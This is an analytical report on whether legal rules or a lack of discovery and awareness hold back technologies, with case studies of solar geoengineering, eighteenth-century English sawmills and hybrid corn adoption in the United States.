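# Regulation or discovery: what limits the development and adoption of technologies

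## The question and how it can be tested

Many technologies that look useful remain undeveloped, or have hardly any users for years after they are invented. One common explanation is that the law forbids the technology, or burdens it so heavily that few people bother with it. The other is that nobody has yet found out what it can do, or that the people who would benefit have not heard of it. The difference matters in practice because repealing a rule does little for a technology that nobody has noticed, and an illegal one will not gain much from publicity.

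Katja Grace, lead researcher at the research group AI Impacts, gives two cases from medicine that show the contrast in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, but nobody made a serious attempt to develop it as a drug until 1939, although no law stood in the way and bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Researchers knew what they wanted to try with vaccines against strep A, a bacterium behind some 500,000 deaths a year worldwide, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s. So penicillin looks like a technology that people overlooked, and the strep A vaccine like one that a regulator stopped. However, Fleming had published his observation, and the active substance was hard to purify, so the eleven-year gap may owe as much to difficult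 chemistry as to inattention.

### Limits, and the one that binds

A legal limit is a law, court order, licence requirement or official payment rule that forbids a technology or makes it more expensive to build or use. Payment rules are included because a treatment that public insurance doesn't cover can be as hard for a patient to get as a banned one.

The word "discovery" often covers two things that should be considered separately. Discovery in the strict sense is finding out that something can be done, either by inventing a technology or by finding a new ability in an existing one. Awareness is whether the people who could use a technology know that it exists and what it can do for them. In 1935, too few of the people who could have used penicillin knew about it. Further discovery may also have been needed, since nobody had yet shown that it could cure a patient. AI researchers use the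 term "capability overhang" for the gap between what existing systems can do and what people use them for.

Factors other than law and knowledge can also limit a technology. It may cost too much, or too few people may want it. A norm, meaning an unwritten rule that a profession or community enforces by disapproval, may keep respectable people away from it. The obstacle may also be inside an organisation, if the person who would have to change the routine is not the one who would gain. Adoption is a person, firm or state's decision to use a technology, and diffusion is the technology's spread through a population. Restraint means not developing or not using a technology that some actor had reason to want, whatever the cause.

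Several limits usually operate at once, so it is more informative to ask which limit binds than whether the law "matters". The binding limit is the one whose removal would raise development or use the most, with all else unchanged.

An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose that 1,000 firms might use a new tool. Of these, 30% know of it, 50% of those who know would gain from it, and the law permits 90% of those who would gain to use it. The number of users is then

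1,000 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 135.

If every firm knew of the tool and the other two shares stayed the same, 450 firms would use it. If only the legal limit were removed, 150 would use it, 15 more than now. If the only change were that every firm stood to gain, 270 would. Awareness is therefore the binding limit by a wide margin. When the total depends only on multiplying the shares together, as it does here, the smallest share always binds, because raising a share to 100% multiplies the total by one over that share.

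In real cases, the shares depend on one another. The firms with most to gain have probably gone looking already, so the 700 that have not heard of the tool may have less use for it. If only 20% of those 700 would gain, telling them all adds 126 users and brings the total to 261, which is below the 270 that would follow if every firm stood to gain. The binding limit is then cost or demand instead of awareness, although the starting figure is still 135 users. The order of changes also matters. Once every firm knows of the tool, lifting the legal restrictions adds 50 users instead of 15, so an early repeal can look useless even though it would add more users later.

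The limits also affect one another, which is harder to put into a formula. A ban discourages the search for uses, since few people will pay to find applications for something they cannot sell, so low awareness of a technology today may be the result of an earlier law. New evidence of harm or benefit can also lead legislators to change the rules. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* adds that restricting use slows the fall in price, because technologies usually get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. AI Impacts interprets the history of nuclear power in this way. If that interpretation is right, a technology that now looks merely uncompetitive might have been competitive under other rules.

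Finally, this arithmetic works better for adoption than for development. Adoption depends on thousands of separate decisions, while a single team in a permissive country can be enough to invent something. A law that covers 90% of the world's laboratories may therefore do little to prevent an invention, but a law that covers 90% of potential users would greatly reduce adoption.

### Catalogues of restraint

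Several researchers have collected cases of technologies that people had reason to want but did not pursue. Most wanted to know whether societies could hold back dangerous AI, but their cases also bear on the wider question. Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of new technologies, sorted historical delays by cause in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). The table pairs each cause with the limit it most resembles.

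| Cause of delay | Example from Maas | Nearest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody saw an easy improvement | The flying shuttle, which reached weaving in 1733 after some five thousand years | Discovery |
| Inventors and investors doubted that the technology was legal | Mechanised sawmills in England, which people wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed | Awareness, of the law itself |
| Local culture favoured something else | Electric cars in the United States, which lost ground after the 1900s as buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring | Demand and norms |
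| Rulers decided against it | A 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan | Law |
| Politicians or officials fought one another | India's nuclear weapons programme and early Soviet long-range missiles | Organisation |
| Earlier choices had drawn money and attention elsewhere | Neural networks, which may have waited decades while funders backed AI built on explicit rules | Cost and organisation |

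Only two of the six causes concern government rules, and in the sawmill example the rule did not exist. This is weak evidence against treating law as the default explanation, because Maas chose the examples to show variety and did not count how often each cause occurs.

Maas also lists projects that governments considered or began and then dropped. They include most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Other examples are Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb, a Soviet computer network called OGAS, and Project Westford, an American scheme to improve radio communication by putting half a billion copper needles in orbit. Governments dropped some of these projects because of treaties and others because of cost, infighting or fear of the consequences.

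AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has the narrower aim of finding cases in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but passed it up out of concern about harms to others. The group has investigated three: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists many more, including airships, fracking and nuclear explosions for construction, but marks them as plausible cases that the group has not studied.

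Challenge trials show how hard it can be to separate the effect of a norm from that of a law. During the Covid-19 pandemic, such trials might have made vaccines available more than a month sooner, a benefit that AI Impacts values at anywhere from billions to trillions of dollars. Nobody ran one for a Covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines on the evidence of ordinary trials. Review boards, which must approve research on human subjects, enforce the restriction, but most of the profession shares the ethical view behind it. A company that defied them would have lost its standing among doctors as well as its licence. AI Impacts concludes that norms restrain most strongly when people disapprove of breaking the regulations as such. It also finds that scientists have unusual influence while a technology is young, because policymakers defer to what they take to be the scientific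 view.

Grace's list overlaps with both catalogues and adds gene drives, human cloning, recreational drugs and much research on human beings. Grace judges that worries about safety or ethics have made all of these move far more slowly than they could have. Grace lists penicillin separately, as a technology that nobody was trying to slow. From both groups, Grace infers that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people assume, so fairly small obstacles can delay something valuable for years. If that is right, it is evidence against any theory with a single cause, because almost any kind of obstacle can stop a technology when the forces behind it are weak.

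### Solar geoengineering: a norm first, and laws later

Solar geoengineering is the clearest case in these catalogues of restraint with little law requiring it. The best-studied version, stratospheric aerosol injection, would spread fine reflective particles in the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Volcanic eruptions can have a similar effect. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, global temperatures fell by roughly half a degree Celsius for about two years. The idea has already been discovered; *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025) traces it to the 1960s. The price does not look prohibitive either. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger estimates direct costs of $1–10 billion a year and global benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country acting alone might gain a net $10 billion or so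 a year. These are order-of-magnitude guesses, and they assume that the side effects would be much less harmful than the warming.

Until 2006 the main obstacle was a taboo, and scientists published only one or two papers a year on the subject. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, broke the taboo with a paper that took the idea seriously, and by 2009 the yearly count had passed 50. Heninger mentions no change in the law or the technology that would explain the increase. General concern about climate change was also rising, so Crutzen's paper may not account for all of it, but the most natural explanation is that the taboo weakened.

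Outdoor experiments remained rare. Heninger counted two attempts since 2010 to run aerosol experiments in the stratosphere, neither of which took place, and blamed sparse funding and campaigns by environmental groups. *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research*, from the Federation of American Scientists, counts 14 outdoor experiments of all types, past and planned, between 2008 and 2028, of which researchers have completed three. In Alameda, California, the city council voted unanimously against a test that would have sprayed sea-salt particles to brighten clouds, largely because the researchers had not told the city about it well in advance. That vote was an official act, so even here norms are hard to separate from law.

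However, there were few binding rules. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) notes that states have proposed two resolutions on the subject at the UN Environment Assembly and adopted neither. *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (Hester and Segall, 2026) says that no US federal agency has clear authority over the technique. A 1972 act requires anyone who modifies the weather to report it, but gives the government no power to refuse permission.

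The norm also limited discovery. Models indicate that aerosols could start to lower the average temperature within months, but Lazard reports that their predictions differ on rainfall in some regions, even on whether it would rise or fall. Governments cite this uncertainty as a reason to hold back, but it persists partly because people oppose experiments.

Since 2023, governments have begun to restrict solar geoengineering. Mexico announced a ban that year after the start-up Make Sunsets released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide there, but The Jakarta Post's *Mexico to ban controversial solar geoengineering* (2023) reported in March that the government had set no date for it. In the United States, Hester and Segall count 133 bills in 38 states since 2023 against solar geoengineering, weather modification or both. Tennessee enacted a ban in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana did so in 2025.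 *Beyond the Ban*, published by SRM360, a non-profit news and information service on solar geoengineering, lists the same three states. The Federation of American Scientists counts 70 bills introduced and one passed in the latest round of state sessions.

Florida's ban on releasing substances to alter the weather or the climate illustrates a legal limit that does not bind. Violating it is a felony, with up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. Hester and Segall report no documented violations, which alone proves nothing because a perfectly effective ban would have none either. But Florida had offered licences for weather modification since 1957, and the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025) found that nobody had applied for one in the previous ten years. People were not modifying the weather when it was legal, so repealing the ban would probably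 change very little.

That could change, because the norm is weakening while the law is getting stricter. *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026) quotes a former UN official who says policymakers are taking a private interest, and some mainstream environmental groups now openly call for research. Investors have funded start-ups such as Stardust. If companies want to run outdoor trials, bans that stop nothing today may start to block them. Legislators also have milder options than bans. In October 2026 the Kenai Peninsula Borough in Alaska chose a permit system after a company's cloud-seeding tests surprised residents. *Climate Permitting Works* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) presents this as a world first, but Florida's old licences cast doubt on that claim.

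### Why a list of cases cannot settle the question

The catalogues show that restraint happens and has many causes. They cannot show how common it is or which cause is usually decisive, because of how the cases were found. AI Impacts looks for cases by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then picks a promising one. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it leaves out technologies that people built despite government bans and legal ones that everyone ignored. Grace's main list includes only delays caused by concerns about safety or ethics, so those were bound to emerge as the causes. The lists also aren't independent, since two of the three come from the same small group.

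Missing records bias the count in the opposite direction. Maas points out that the public remembers new weapons and failed treaties, while a machine that nobody built is barely recorded, if at all. Some ideas were never written down. The true number of abandoned technologies is therefore probably higher than any list suggests, and the recorded ones are likely to be large state projects, which may have had unusual reasons for stopping.

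Motives are also hard to establish. Officials who cancel a project have reason to give an explanation that reflects well on them, and historians later reconstruct the real one from the surviving evidence. Excalibur, for example, was an American plan in the 1980s to defend against missiles with X-ray lasers. Maas counts it among the projects that the United States gave up because of risks and treaty commitments. AI Impacts lists it outside its main category, among other failures to pursue an apparent advantage, and has not investigated it. Physicists disputed whether the laser could ever have worked.

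That last possibility is the most troublesome, because whenever a technology was not built, a sceptic can reply that it was never viable and that the people in charge knew it. Maas thinks observers give this reply too readily, and cites cases in which fear of the risks, treaty obligations or public pressure appear to have been decisive. He may well be right, but if a technology was never built, we cannot observe whether it would have been viable. The problem is smaller where somebody else went ahead, as the French did with nuclear power when the Italians stopped, or where the same people took up the technology later.

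### Three positions and what each predicts

People who think law is usually the binding limit can cite the strep A trials, and they also have a theory of why bad rules last. AI Impacts observes that regulators are blamed for approving something that goes wrong but not for failing to approve something useful. Rules made under those incentives will tend to be too strict. If they are right, use of a technology should rise soon after a law restricting it is repealed, and should differ sharply between neighbouring places that have the same knowledge but different laws.

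Others argue that knowledge is the main limit. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes the boldest version of this argument, claiming that technologies arrive once their prerequisites exist and that bans only delay them. The three run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have a stake in the conclusion, but their evidence deserves an answer. They point out that Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and that lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They argue that restrictions on nuclear power matter little because coal and gas do the same job. They concede that human cloning is a real counterexample, but reply that only one generation has passed and that cloning would take decades to bring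 benefits.

The point about substitutes is good, and it implies that a ban on something irreplaceable is a much harder test of the law's strength. The reply about cloning is less satisfactory, because if every ban that holds is a delay that has not ended yet, no observation could count against the theory. An essay from the Cosmos Institute calls the belief closer to faith than to a law of history. The flying shuttle also fits the theory badly, since weavers apparently had what they needed to make it for millennia. It fits a weaker version of the knowledge view, in which people overlook useful things for a long time. That version predicts that demonstrations, training and free information will raise use without any change in the law, and that many legal technologies will go unused until somebody provides them.

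Another view is that neither law nor knowledge is usually decisive. Its best argument is that a technology can be worth a great deal to society but rather little to anyone able to build it. AI Impacts gives this as the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. For example, Pfizer and Moderna might have earned hardly any more by delivering their vaccines two months sooner. If this view is correct, both repeals and information campaigns will achieve less than hoped, and use will change when prices, wages or professional opinion change. It is also the easiest view to hold lazily, because "something else" can explain any outcome, so its proponents have to name the limit in advance for it to be worth testing.

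Telling the three limits apart requires a case in which one changed while the others stayed roughly the same. The best cases are natural experiments, in which an event outside the researcher's control changes one factor for some people and not for others, so the researcher can compare how the two groups behave afterwards. Cases that meet or come close to this standard range from eighteenth-century English sawmills to export controls on the chips used for frontier AI (the most capable models of the day). Few are perfect, in part because governments often lift a ban when demand for the technology has already grown, so some of the later rise in use would have happened anyway.

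## Sawmills in England: a ban that people only believed in

For much of the eighteenth century, many people in England believed that Parliament had banned powered sawmills, though it almost certainly had not. From the late 1750s, a society in London worked to correct the mistake, gave a prize for one working mill and promoted a second. The country's forests and roads changed little during this time, so the case is fairly close to an experiment on the effect of legal doubt, which Maas believes delayed England's adoption of sawmills.

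A sawmill of the period was a simple machine. Wind or water turned a wheel, and a crank attached to the wheel moved a frame of blades up and down, cutting into a log as it slid forward. English sawyers instead worked in pairs at a pit, one standing on the log to guide a long saw and the other pulling it down from below.

*Eighteenth Century Britain's Missing Sawmills* (Cooney, 1991) lists sawmills near Augsburg in 1337 and in Norway in 1530. The Dutch built their first wind-driven sawmill in 1592, and by 1630 they had 53 along the river Zaan, north of Amsterdam. Britain had almost none for most of the eighteenth century, although nobody took a census, so the exact number is unknown.

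The English knew about sawmills, so ignorance doesn't explain the difference. Forman's *Mill Sawing in Seventeenth-Century Massachusetts* cites a 1604 letter about a sawmill under construction in Yorkshire and a 1610 book that describes one in Herefordshire driving a dozen saws. Brixton Windmill's *Other Lambeth Mills* places a Dutch-style mill by the Thames in 1658, where the Royal Festival Hall is now. English carpenters could also build sawmills when someone paid them to. Candee's *Merchant and Millwright* describes three who signed a contract in 1634 to build one in what is now Maine, and counts more than 60 mills on that stretch of the New England coast by 1700.

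### An act that nobody has found

The *Builder's Dictionary* of 1734 was a respected manual, endorsed by the architect Nicholas Hawksmoor and two colleagues. Its entry on sawing states that mills had lately begun to appear in England but that Parliament "thought fit to prohibit them", because they would ruin the sawyers and their families. Chambers' *Cyclopaedia* repeated this in 1743, as did others in 1754 and as late as 1819–20. The claim may be older than 1734. *London's First Commercial Sawmill* (Bowett 2008) quotes an almost identical sentence from a builder's dictionary that Richard Neve published in 1726, although Cooney reports finding nothing on the subject there.

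Cooney searched the journals of the House of Commons from 1660 to 1734, the records of the Lords and an index of the statutes in force up to 1761. None contained an act against sawmills or a proposal for one, and the records from 1734 to 1852 contained no repeal. A fire destroyed part of Parliament's archive in 1834, so the search can't be conclusive. Still, the index of statutes dates from well before the fire and should have listed any ban in force.

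The state's only recorded action is an order of 1635 in which Charles I forbade the use of a single wind-powered sawmill. The king gave that order a century before the dictionary entry, which refers to a recent decision by Parliament. Cooney speculates that a friend of the sawyers slipped the claim into the dictionary to help them. Readers had little reason to find it odd, since old laws against machines did exist. In 1802, cloth workers in Wiltshire and Somerset rioted against the gig mill, a machine for dressing cloth, after learning that an ancient statute prohibited it.

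An imagined ban deters investors in the same way as a real one, because they stay away if they expect a penalty. A legislature cannot repeal an imagined ban, but the obstacle disappears for anyone who checks the statute book or sees a neighbour running a mill undisturbed. Such a belief should therefore not last long where many people want to build mills. Cooney makes a similar point when he argues that the reference works would hardly have gone on repeating the claim if sawmills had been numerous. The absence of mills thus helped to sustain a belief that may itself have discouraged people from building them.

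### The campaign to remove the obstacles

The Society for the Encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce, a London body that gave prizes for useful inventions, had decided by the late 1750s that the ban was a myth. Robert Dossie, an active member, said so in print in 1768. He wrote that people "almost universally believed" sawmills to be illegal, and that this belief was "perhaps, the principal cause" of there being so few attempts to build them.

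This is the best evidence that the belief deterred anyone, and it comes from a man with an interest in making the Society's campaign look important. Cooney names no investor who gave up a mill for fear of the law. According to Cooney, Dossie elsewhere gave fear of violence as the main cause, and Bowett finds a third reason in the same book, which is that sawing at home did not pay. We can reasonably accept that legal doubt put some people off, but Dossie's testimony does not show how many.

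In 1758 the Society also proposed a series of prizes, payable over four years, for whoever first built and ran a sawmill. James Stansfield, a carpenter from Bingley in Yorkshire, travelled to Norway, Holland and Sweden to study the machines, and won. His mill worked but did not make a profit. Bingley used too little timber to keep it busy, and Stansfield could not afford to buy logs and sell boards further afield. Dossie also complained that such a remote mill had no influence as an example.

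Stansfield was passing through London on his way to emigrate to America when the Society persuaded him to join Charles Dingley, a rich timber merchant. He used Dingley's capital to build a wind-powered mill at Limehouse, beside the Thames and in the middle of the country's largest timber market. The mill cost £4,454 and, according to Cooney, had 36 saws.

On 10 May 1768 about 500 people broke into Dingley's sawmill. The Regional Furniture Society's *A case of proto-Luddism* reproduces the chief clerk Christopher Richardson's evidence from the trial of one of the accused. The crowd told Richardson that the mill was running while thousands of them were "starving for want of bread". He replied that it had taken no work from them. One of their leaders conceded that this might be true, but said the mill would take their work later and had to come down. They cut the shafts of the sails and destroyed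 the saws and frames. Nobody in Richardson's account called the mill illegal, although a crowd that believed in the ban would have had good reason to mention it. This is only one clerk's short testimony, but it suggests that the sawyers' hostility did not depend on the supposed law.

In 1769 Parliament awarded Dingley £2,000 for the riot damage to his sawmill, more than the £1,231 that the repairs cost, and made it a felony to damage a sawmill. The new act should also have settled any remaining doubt about whether sawmills were legal, at least for merchants who followed such matters. Within about ten years, then, the Society had publicly denied the ban, two mills had shown that the machine worked, and Parliament had acted to protect sawmills.

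Few mills followed. Daniel Lysons wrote in his 1795 survey (available on British History Online) that Dingley's mill "still exists, but has not been employed for many years". Cooney had guessed in his first article that the mill was at least not a commercial failure, but he withdrew the guess in a second, *Eighteenth Century Britain's Missing Sawmills* (1998), after learning of Lysons's remark. It is unclear why the mill closed. Dingley was already short of money in 1767 and died in 1769, and his trading partner went bankrupt or close to it ten years later, so the mill may have closed because of bad luck even though it could have been profitable.

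The Society nevertheless declared in 1782 that sawmills were "now firmly established in England". Cooney doubts this, because the Society gave no numbers or places and there is little other evidence of mills before 1800. Bowett is more inclined to believe it because of the customs returns for wainscot, the good oak that joiners and cabinet-makers used. Imports of ready-sawn wainscot from Holland fell from 173,152 boards in 1760 to 81,874 in 1780 and 9,689 in 1800, and merchants turned to Baltic logs, which had to be sawn in Britain.

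The timing does not fit very well. In 1780 Britain imported only 359 loads of wainscot logs, at 50 cubic feet to the load. A standard board contained one cubic foot, so those logs could have replaced at most a fifth of the Dutch boards that had disappeared since 1760. Log imports rose to 6,587 loads by 1793, but in 1787 the government had raised the duty on sawn wainscot much more than the duty on logs. The returns show that more sawing moved to Britain, but they are little evidence of how much of it was done by machine, because hand sawyers could have cut the logs.

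### Timber, transport and the Dutch

If neither the law nor the machine was the main obstacle to sawmills, a shortage of timber may have been. This was Cooney's first explanation. A mill was expensive and had to run steadily to repay its cost, which required a lot of wood nearby. Britain had little forest, few rivers suitable for floating logs, and no canal network until late in the century. Carrying timber twenty miles by road roughly doubled its cost. A pair of sawyers, by contrast, could dig a pit wherever a tree had fallen, and their employer didn't have to pay them when trade was slack.

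The historian Patrick O'Brien pointed out a weakness in this argument: Britain imported a great deal of timber, which a mill in a port could have sawn. The objection is strong because the Dutch sawmills on the Zaan also relied on imported wood and prospered, so on the face of it a mill at Limehouse should have been able to do the same.

Cooney accepted that O'Brien's point weakened his explanation, and in the second article he put more weight on competition and demand. The Dutch had the most efficient merchant ships of the age, which brought in cheap Baltic timber, and they floated more timber down the Rhine. Their mills could saw in four or five days what took sixty days by hand. Above all, the mills had a large customer nearby in the shipyards along the Zaan. The yards and mills grew together, and some yards owned mills. At the peak in 1731 the Dutch had 450 sawmills, 256 of them on that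 river. British shipbuilding was scattered along the coast, so no single place offered comparable demand. A new mill in London had to compete with a Dutch industry that was already large and well organised.

By Bowett's figures, the import duty on oak in 1751 was about 2d per cubic foot for unsawn timber and 5d for wainscot boards. Importing a log instead of a board therefore saved 3d in duty on a standard board, but a hand sawyer charged about 18d to cut it. (Bowett takes the sawyer's rate from a price guide of 1818, so the rate in the 1750s was probably lower.) This explains why London bought Dutch boards instead of having its own sawyers cut oak logs.

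It does not explain why nobody built a mill, since a mill would have avoided most of the 18d. The duties even gave a London mill an advantage over a Dutch one of 5–8% of the price of a board. If the Limehouse mill could not compete in wainscot, the Dutch must have had a larger advantage than that in timber, freight and sawing combined. They may well have had one, but Cooney found no business records from which to compare the costs of sawing by hand and by machine, or of sawing in London and on the Zaan. He inferred his explanation from where mills appeared and where they did not.

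### The mills on the Spey

The best place to test that inference is the River Spey in north-east Scotland. Unlike most of Britain, it had large forests upstream, a river that carried the logs down, and access for ships that could take the sawn wood to England. The York Buildings Company, a London waterworks firm that had expanded into Highland timber, had at least 20 water-powered sawmills there by 1735, but it lost money despite these good conditions. William Osbourne, the leading timber merchant of Hull, did better from 1786 to about 1806. His mills at the river's mouth supplied his own shipyard, a small version of the Dutch arrangement. A third firm was sawing there in the 1820s.

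The comparison supports Cooney, since the same Parliament governed both countries and mills appeared where wood, water and a buyer came together. Two of the three investors were based in London and one in Hull, so Englishmen were willing to invest in sawmills when the site was right. But the Spey differed from London in other ways. The dictionaries described a ban on mills in England, and Scotland had used sawmills since the mid-seventeenth century. Bowett adds that labour was scarce there, so fewer sawyers would have been there to object.

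The same difficulty arises with New England, where Forman found at least one sawmill in nearly every Massachusetts township by 1700. The colonists had plenty of timber and streams, but carpenters there also earned two or three times the English wage. Forman thinks England lacked sawmills mainly because it had surplus labour. He quotes Maurice Wynne, a Welshman writing from Hamburg in 1623, who would have recommended sawmills to England "were it not that it would hinder the employment of poor men". Cheap labour and sawyers' anger are hard to separate as causes, because both arise when many people depend on the work.

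Cooney doubts that fear of riot was decisive, because textile workers also smashed machines and the textile industry mechanised anyway. Expected profits in textiles were large enough to justify the risk. Cooney allows in the second article that the same threat could have stopped a sawmill if its owner expected only a modest return. Parliament's payment to Dingley did not guarantee compensation for the next owner, and the felony act did not address quieter intimidation of the men who worked at a mill. Around 1805 London sawyers destroyed two more mills, both driven by horses. Fear of violence may therefore have remained an obstacle long after the legal question was settled, though higher profits would probably have overcome it.

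Profits did improve in the nineteenth century. During the wars with France, Britain put heavy duties on European timber, especially sawn softwood, to encourage supplies from Canada. The Canadians found it easier to ship squared logs than boards, so the sawing was done in Britain. Cities were growing quickly, and with steam the mills no longer depended on wind or water. An essay on Dickens Journals Online dates London's first steam sawmills to about 1815, while a sawyer's recollection that Cooney cites would put them a few years earlier. By 1850 London had 68. Sawyers petitioned Parliament against the mills in the 1820s and again in the 1840s, without success.

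The law contributed to this growth through taxes on foreign boards, rather than through anyone's discovery that sawmills were legal. Rees's *Manufacturing Industry* still repeated the story of the ban in 1819–20, half a century after Dossie denied it, so the correction had not reached everyone. By then Londoners were building steam sawmills regardless.

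## Hybrid corn in the United States: a useful seed that no law restrained

In the 1930s American farmers began to buy hybrid corn, a new kind of seed bred for larger harvests. Some later laws forbade genetically modified crops, but no law forbade hybrid corn. It still took years to spread. *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers' Adoption* (Sutch, 2011) reports that hybrids made up 0.1% of US corn acreage in 1933 and 96.3% in 1960. Since the law did not cause the delay, something else must have. Farmers may not have known about the seed or trusted it, nobody may have bred a version for their land, or it may not have been profitable.

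In one of the two best-known studies of the delay, the sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross asked individual farmers in Iowa how they had come to plant the seed. In the other, *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches compared the seed's spread across states and farming districts.

### How breeders made the seed

Ordinary corn is open-pollinated, meaning the wind carries pollen between plants, and farmers traditionally saved seed from their own harvest. To make a hybrid, a breeder first fertilises plants with their own pollen for four or more generations. Plants within each resulting inbred line are genetically identical, but they are weak and yield little because inbreeding pairs up harmful versions of genes that a healthy copy used to mask. The breeder then crosses two unrelated lines. Each tends to supply healthy copies of genes that are defective in the other, so the offspring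 regain their vigour. The breeder still has to find out which crosses do much better than the original corn, since only some do.

The geneticists G. H. Shull and E. M. East were recommending such crosses by about 1908, but, as Griliches explains, the seed would have been too expensive. It had to grow on a feeble inbred plant, which produced few seeds, and their sizes did not suit planting machines. In 1918 Donald Jones of the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station proposed the double cross as a solution. The breeder crosses line A with line B and line C with line D, then crosses the two vigorous offspring, so that the seed for sale grows on a productive plant. Even so, Monthly Review's *The Political Economy of Hybrid Corn* describes hybrid breeding as slow and costly.

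Farmers had to buy new hybrid seed every year to keep the full benefit. When hybrid plants pollinate one another, their genes recombine, some of the harmful pairs return, and the next crop is weaker and less uniform. Buying seed every year made hybrids more expensive to use, but seed companies could expect repeat sales, which gave them a good reason to send salesmen to farmers who had never heard of the product.

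### What farmers in two Iowa communities remembered

Hybrid corn seed left the experimental stage in about 1927. Ryan and Gross report in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities* that practically all Iowa farmers were using it a little over ten years later, although some had started at least ten years before others. The Iowa Agricultural Experiment Station funded the study in 1942. According to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*, Ryan, a professor at Iowa State, assigned Gross, his research assistant, to interview 300 farmers in the communities of Scranton and Grand Junction.

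*The Diffusion Process* (Bohlen and Beal, 1957), a summary of 35 studies of how farmers take up new ideas, reports that farmers first tried hybrid corn about five years, on average, after hearing of it. Most then planted only a little, six acres on average. In their 1943 article on the interviews, Ryan and Gross found that farmers had mostly first heard of the seed from salesmen, but that neighbours did more to persuade them to try it.

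Salesmen played an unusual role in the spread of hybrid corn. Across all the practices that Bohlen and Beal covered, from weedkiller to deep freezers, salesmen and dealers ranked last as a source of information at every stage, behind the mass media, government agencies and neighbours. Farmers suspected them of pushing a product. Seed companies may have tried harder than most to reach farmers because they could hope to sell them seed every year, but farmers still wanted a neighbour's opinion before they planted.

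Caution probably explains some of the five years. A trial of corn takes a whole season, and a good harvest on six acres may be due to the soil or the weather. Bohlen and Beal also mention that in many communities farmers gained status from being good judges of seed corn, and lost it when they began to buy hybrids. This obstacle had largely disappeared by 1957, when farmers were asking for new hybrids before the experiment stations had time to multiply the seed.

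But a farmer who had heard of hybrid corn could not always buy it. Time reported that practically nobody grew it commercially until 1933, and that for some years afterwards seed was too scarce for growers to choose between tested hybrids. A farmer who first planted it in 1937, after the average five-year wait, would have heard of it in 1932, when hardly any was on sale, so for at least a year he was held back by short supply rather than hesitation.

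The dates also depend on farmers' memories of events up to fifteen years earlier, and farmers had more reason to remember first planting the seed than first hearing of it. The true gap between the two was longer than five years if they dated the hearing too late, but it may have been shorter if they wanted to seem well informed and dated it too early. Some may have preferred to credit a neighbour rather than a salesman with changing their minds. Interviews in 1942 would also have missed anyone who had given up farming during the Depression, and those farmers may have been slower than the rest to try something new.

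### Three numbers for each region

Griliches found that hybrid corn spread along an S-shaped curve almost everywhere, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. He described each area with a logistic curve:

P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here P is the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrids in year t, and e is the constant 2.718. K is the ceiling, the percentage at which the spread levels off. The slope, b, sets the speed, and a moves the whole curve earlier or later. Griliches defined an area's origin, or starting date, as the year hybrids reached 10% of its corn acreage. With a ceiling of 100%, hybrids take four years to go from 12% to 88% if the slope is 1, and eight years if it is 0.5.

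Two invented regions illustrate how the starting date, slope and ceiling affect adoption. The northern region reaches 10% in 1936, with a slope of 1 and a ceiling of 100%. If t counts the years since 1936, a is −2.20, and in 1940 hybrids cover 100 / (1 + e^−1.80), or 86%. The southern region reaches 10% in 1946, with a slope of 0.5 and a ceiling of 80%. If t counts the years since 1946, a is −1.95, and in 1950 hybrids cover 80 / (1 + e^−0.05), or 41%.

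In 1946 the northern region is at almost 100% and the southern one at 10%. If the southern region had started in 1936 but kept its own slope and ceiling, it would have reached 76% by 1946, so its late start accounts for 66 of the 90 percentage points between them. In the long run the starting date makes no difference, but the southern region stays 20 points behind because its ceiling is lower. The main limit on adoption can therefore depend on the year being measured.

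Hybrids reached 10% of corn acreage in parts of Iowa and northern Illinois in 1936, but in parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, warns against blaming southern farmers for this delay. A hybrid bred for Iowa's growing season often did badly elsewhere, so breeders had to use Jones's method to develop new hybrids for each locality, and good ones for the South only began to appear in the mid-1940s. In this report's terms, a lack of discovery limited adoption in the South. Publicity there in 1938 would not have helped, because suitable seed did not yet exist.

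Breeders and seed companies went first where they expected to sell most. Griliches ranked areas by how much of their farmland grew corn and by how early hybrids arrived, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.7, or 0.9 without the Southeast. Hybrids also spread faster from east to west than from north to south, because places at the same latitude have growing seasons of similar length. Public research mattered too. The experiment stations of Minnesota and Wisconsin did more than the size of their states' corn crops would suggest, while most southern stations produced little of importance until the mid-1940s. Farmers were free to plant hybrids, but seed companies may have been less free to supply them in the Southeast, where Griliches mentions obstacles "put in the way of private seed companies". He does not explain in that passage what the obstacles were or who was responsible.

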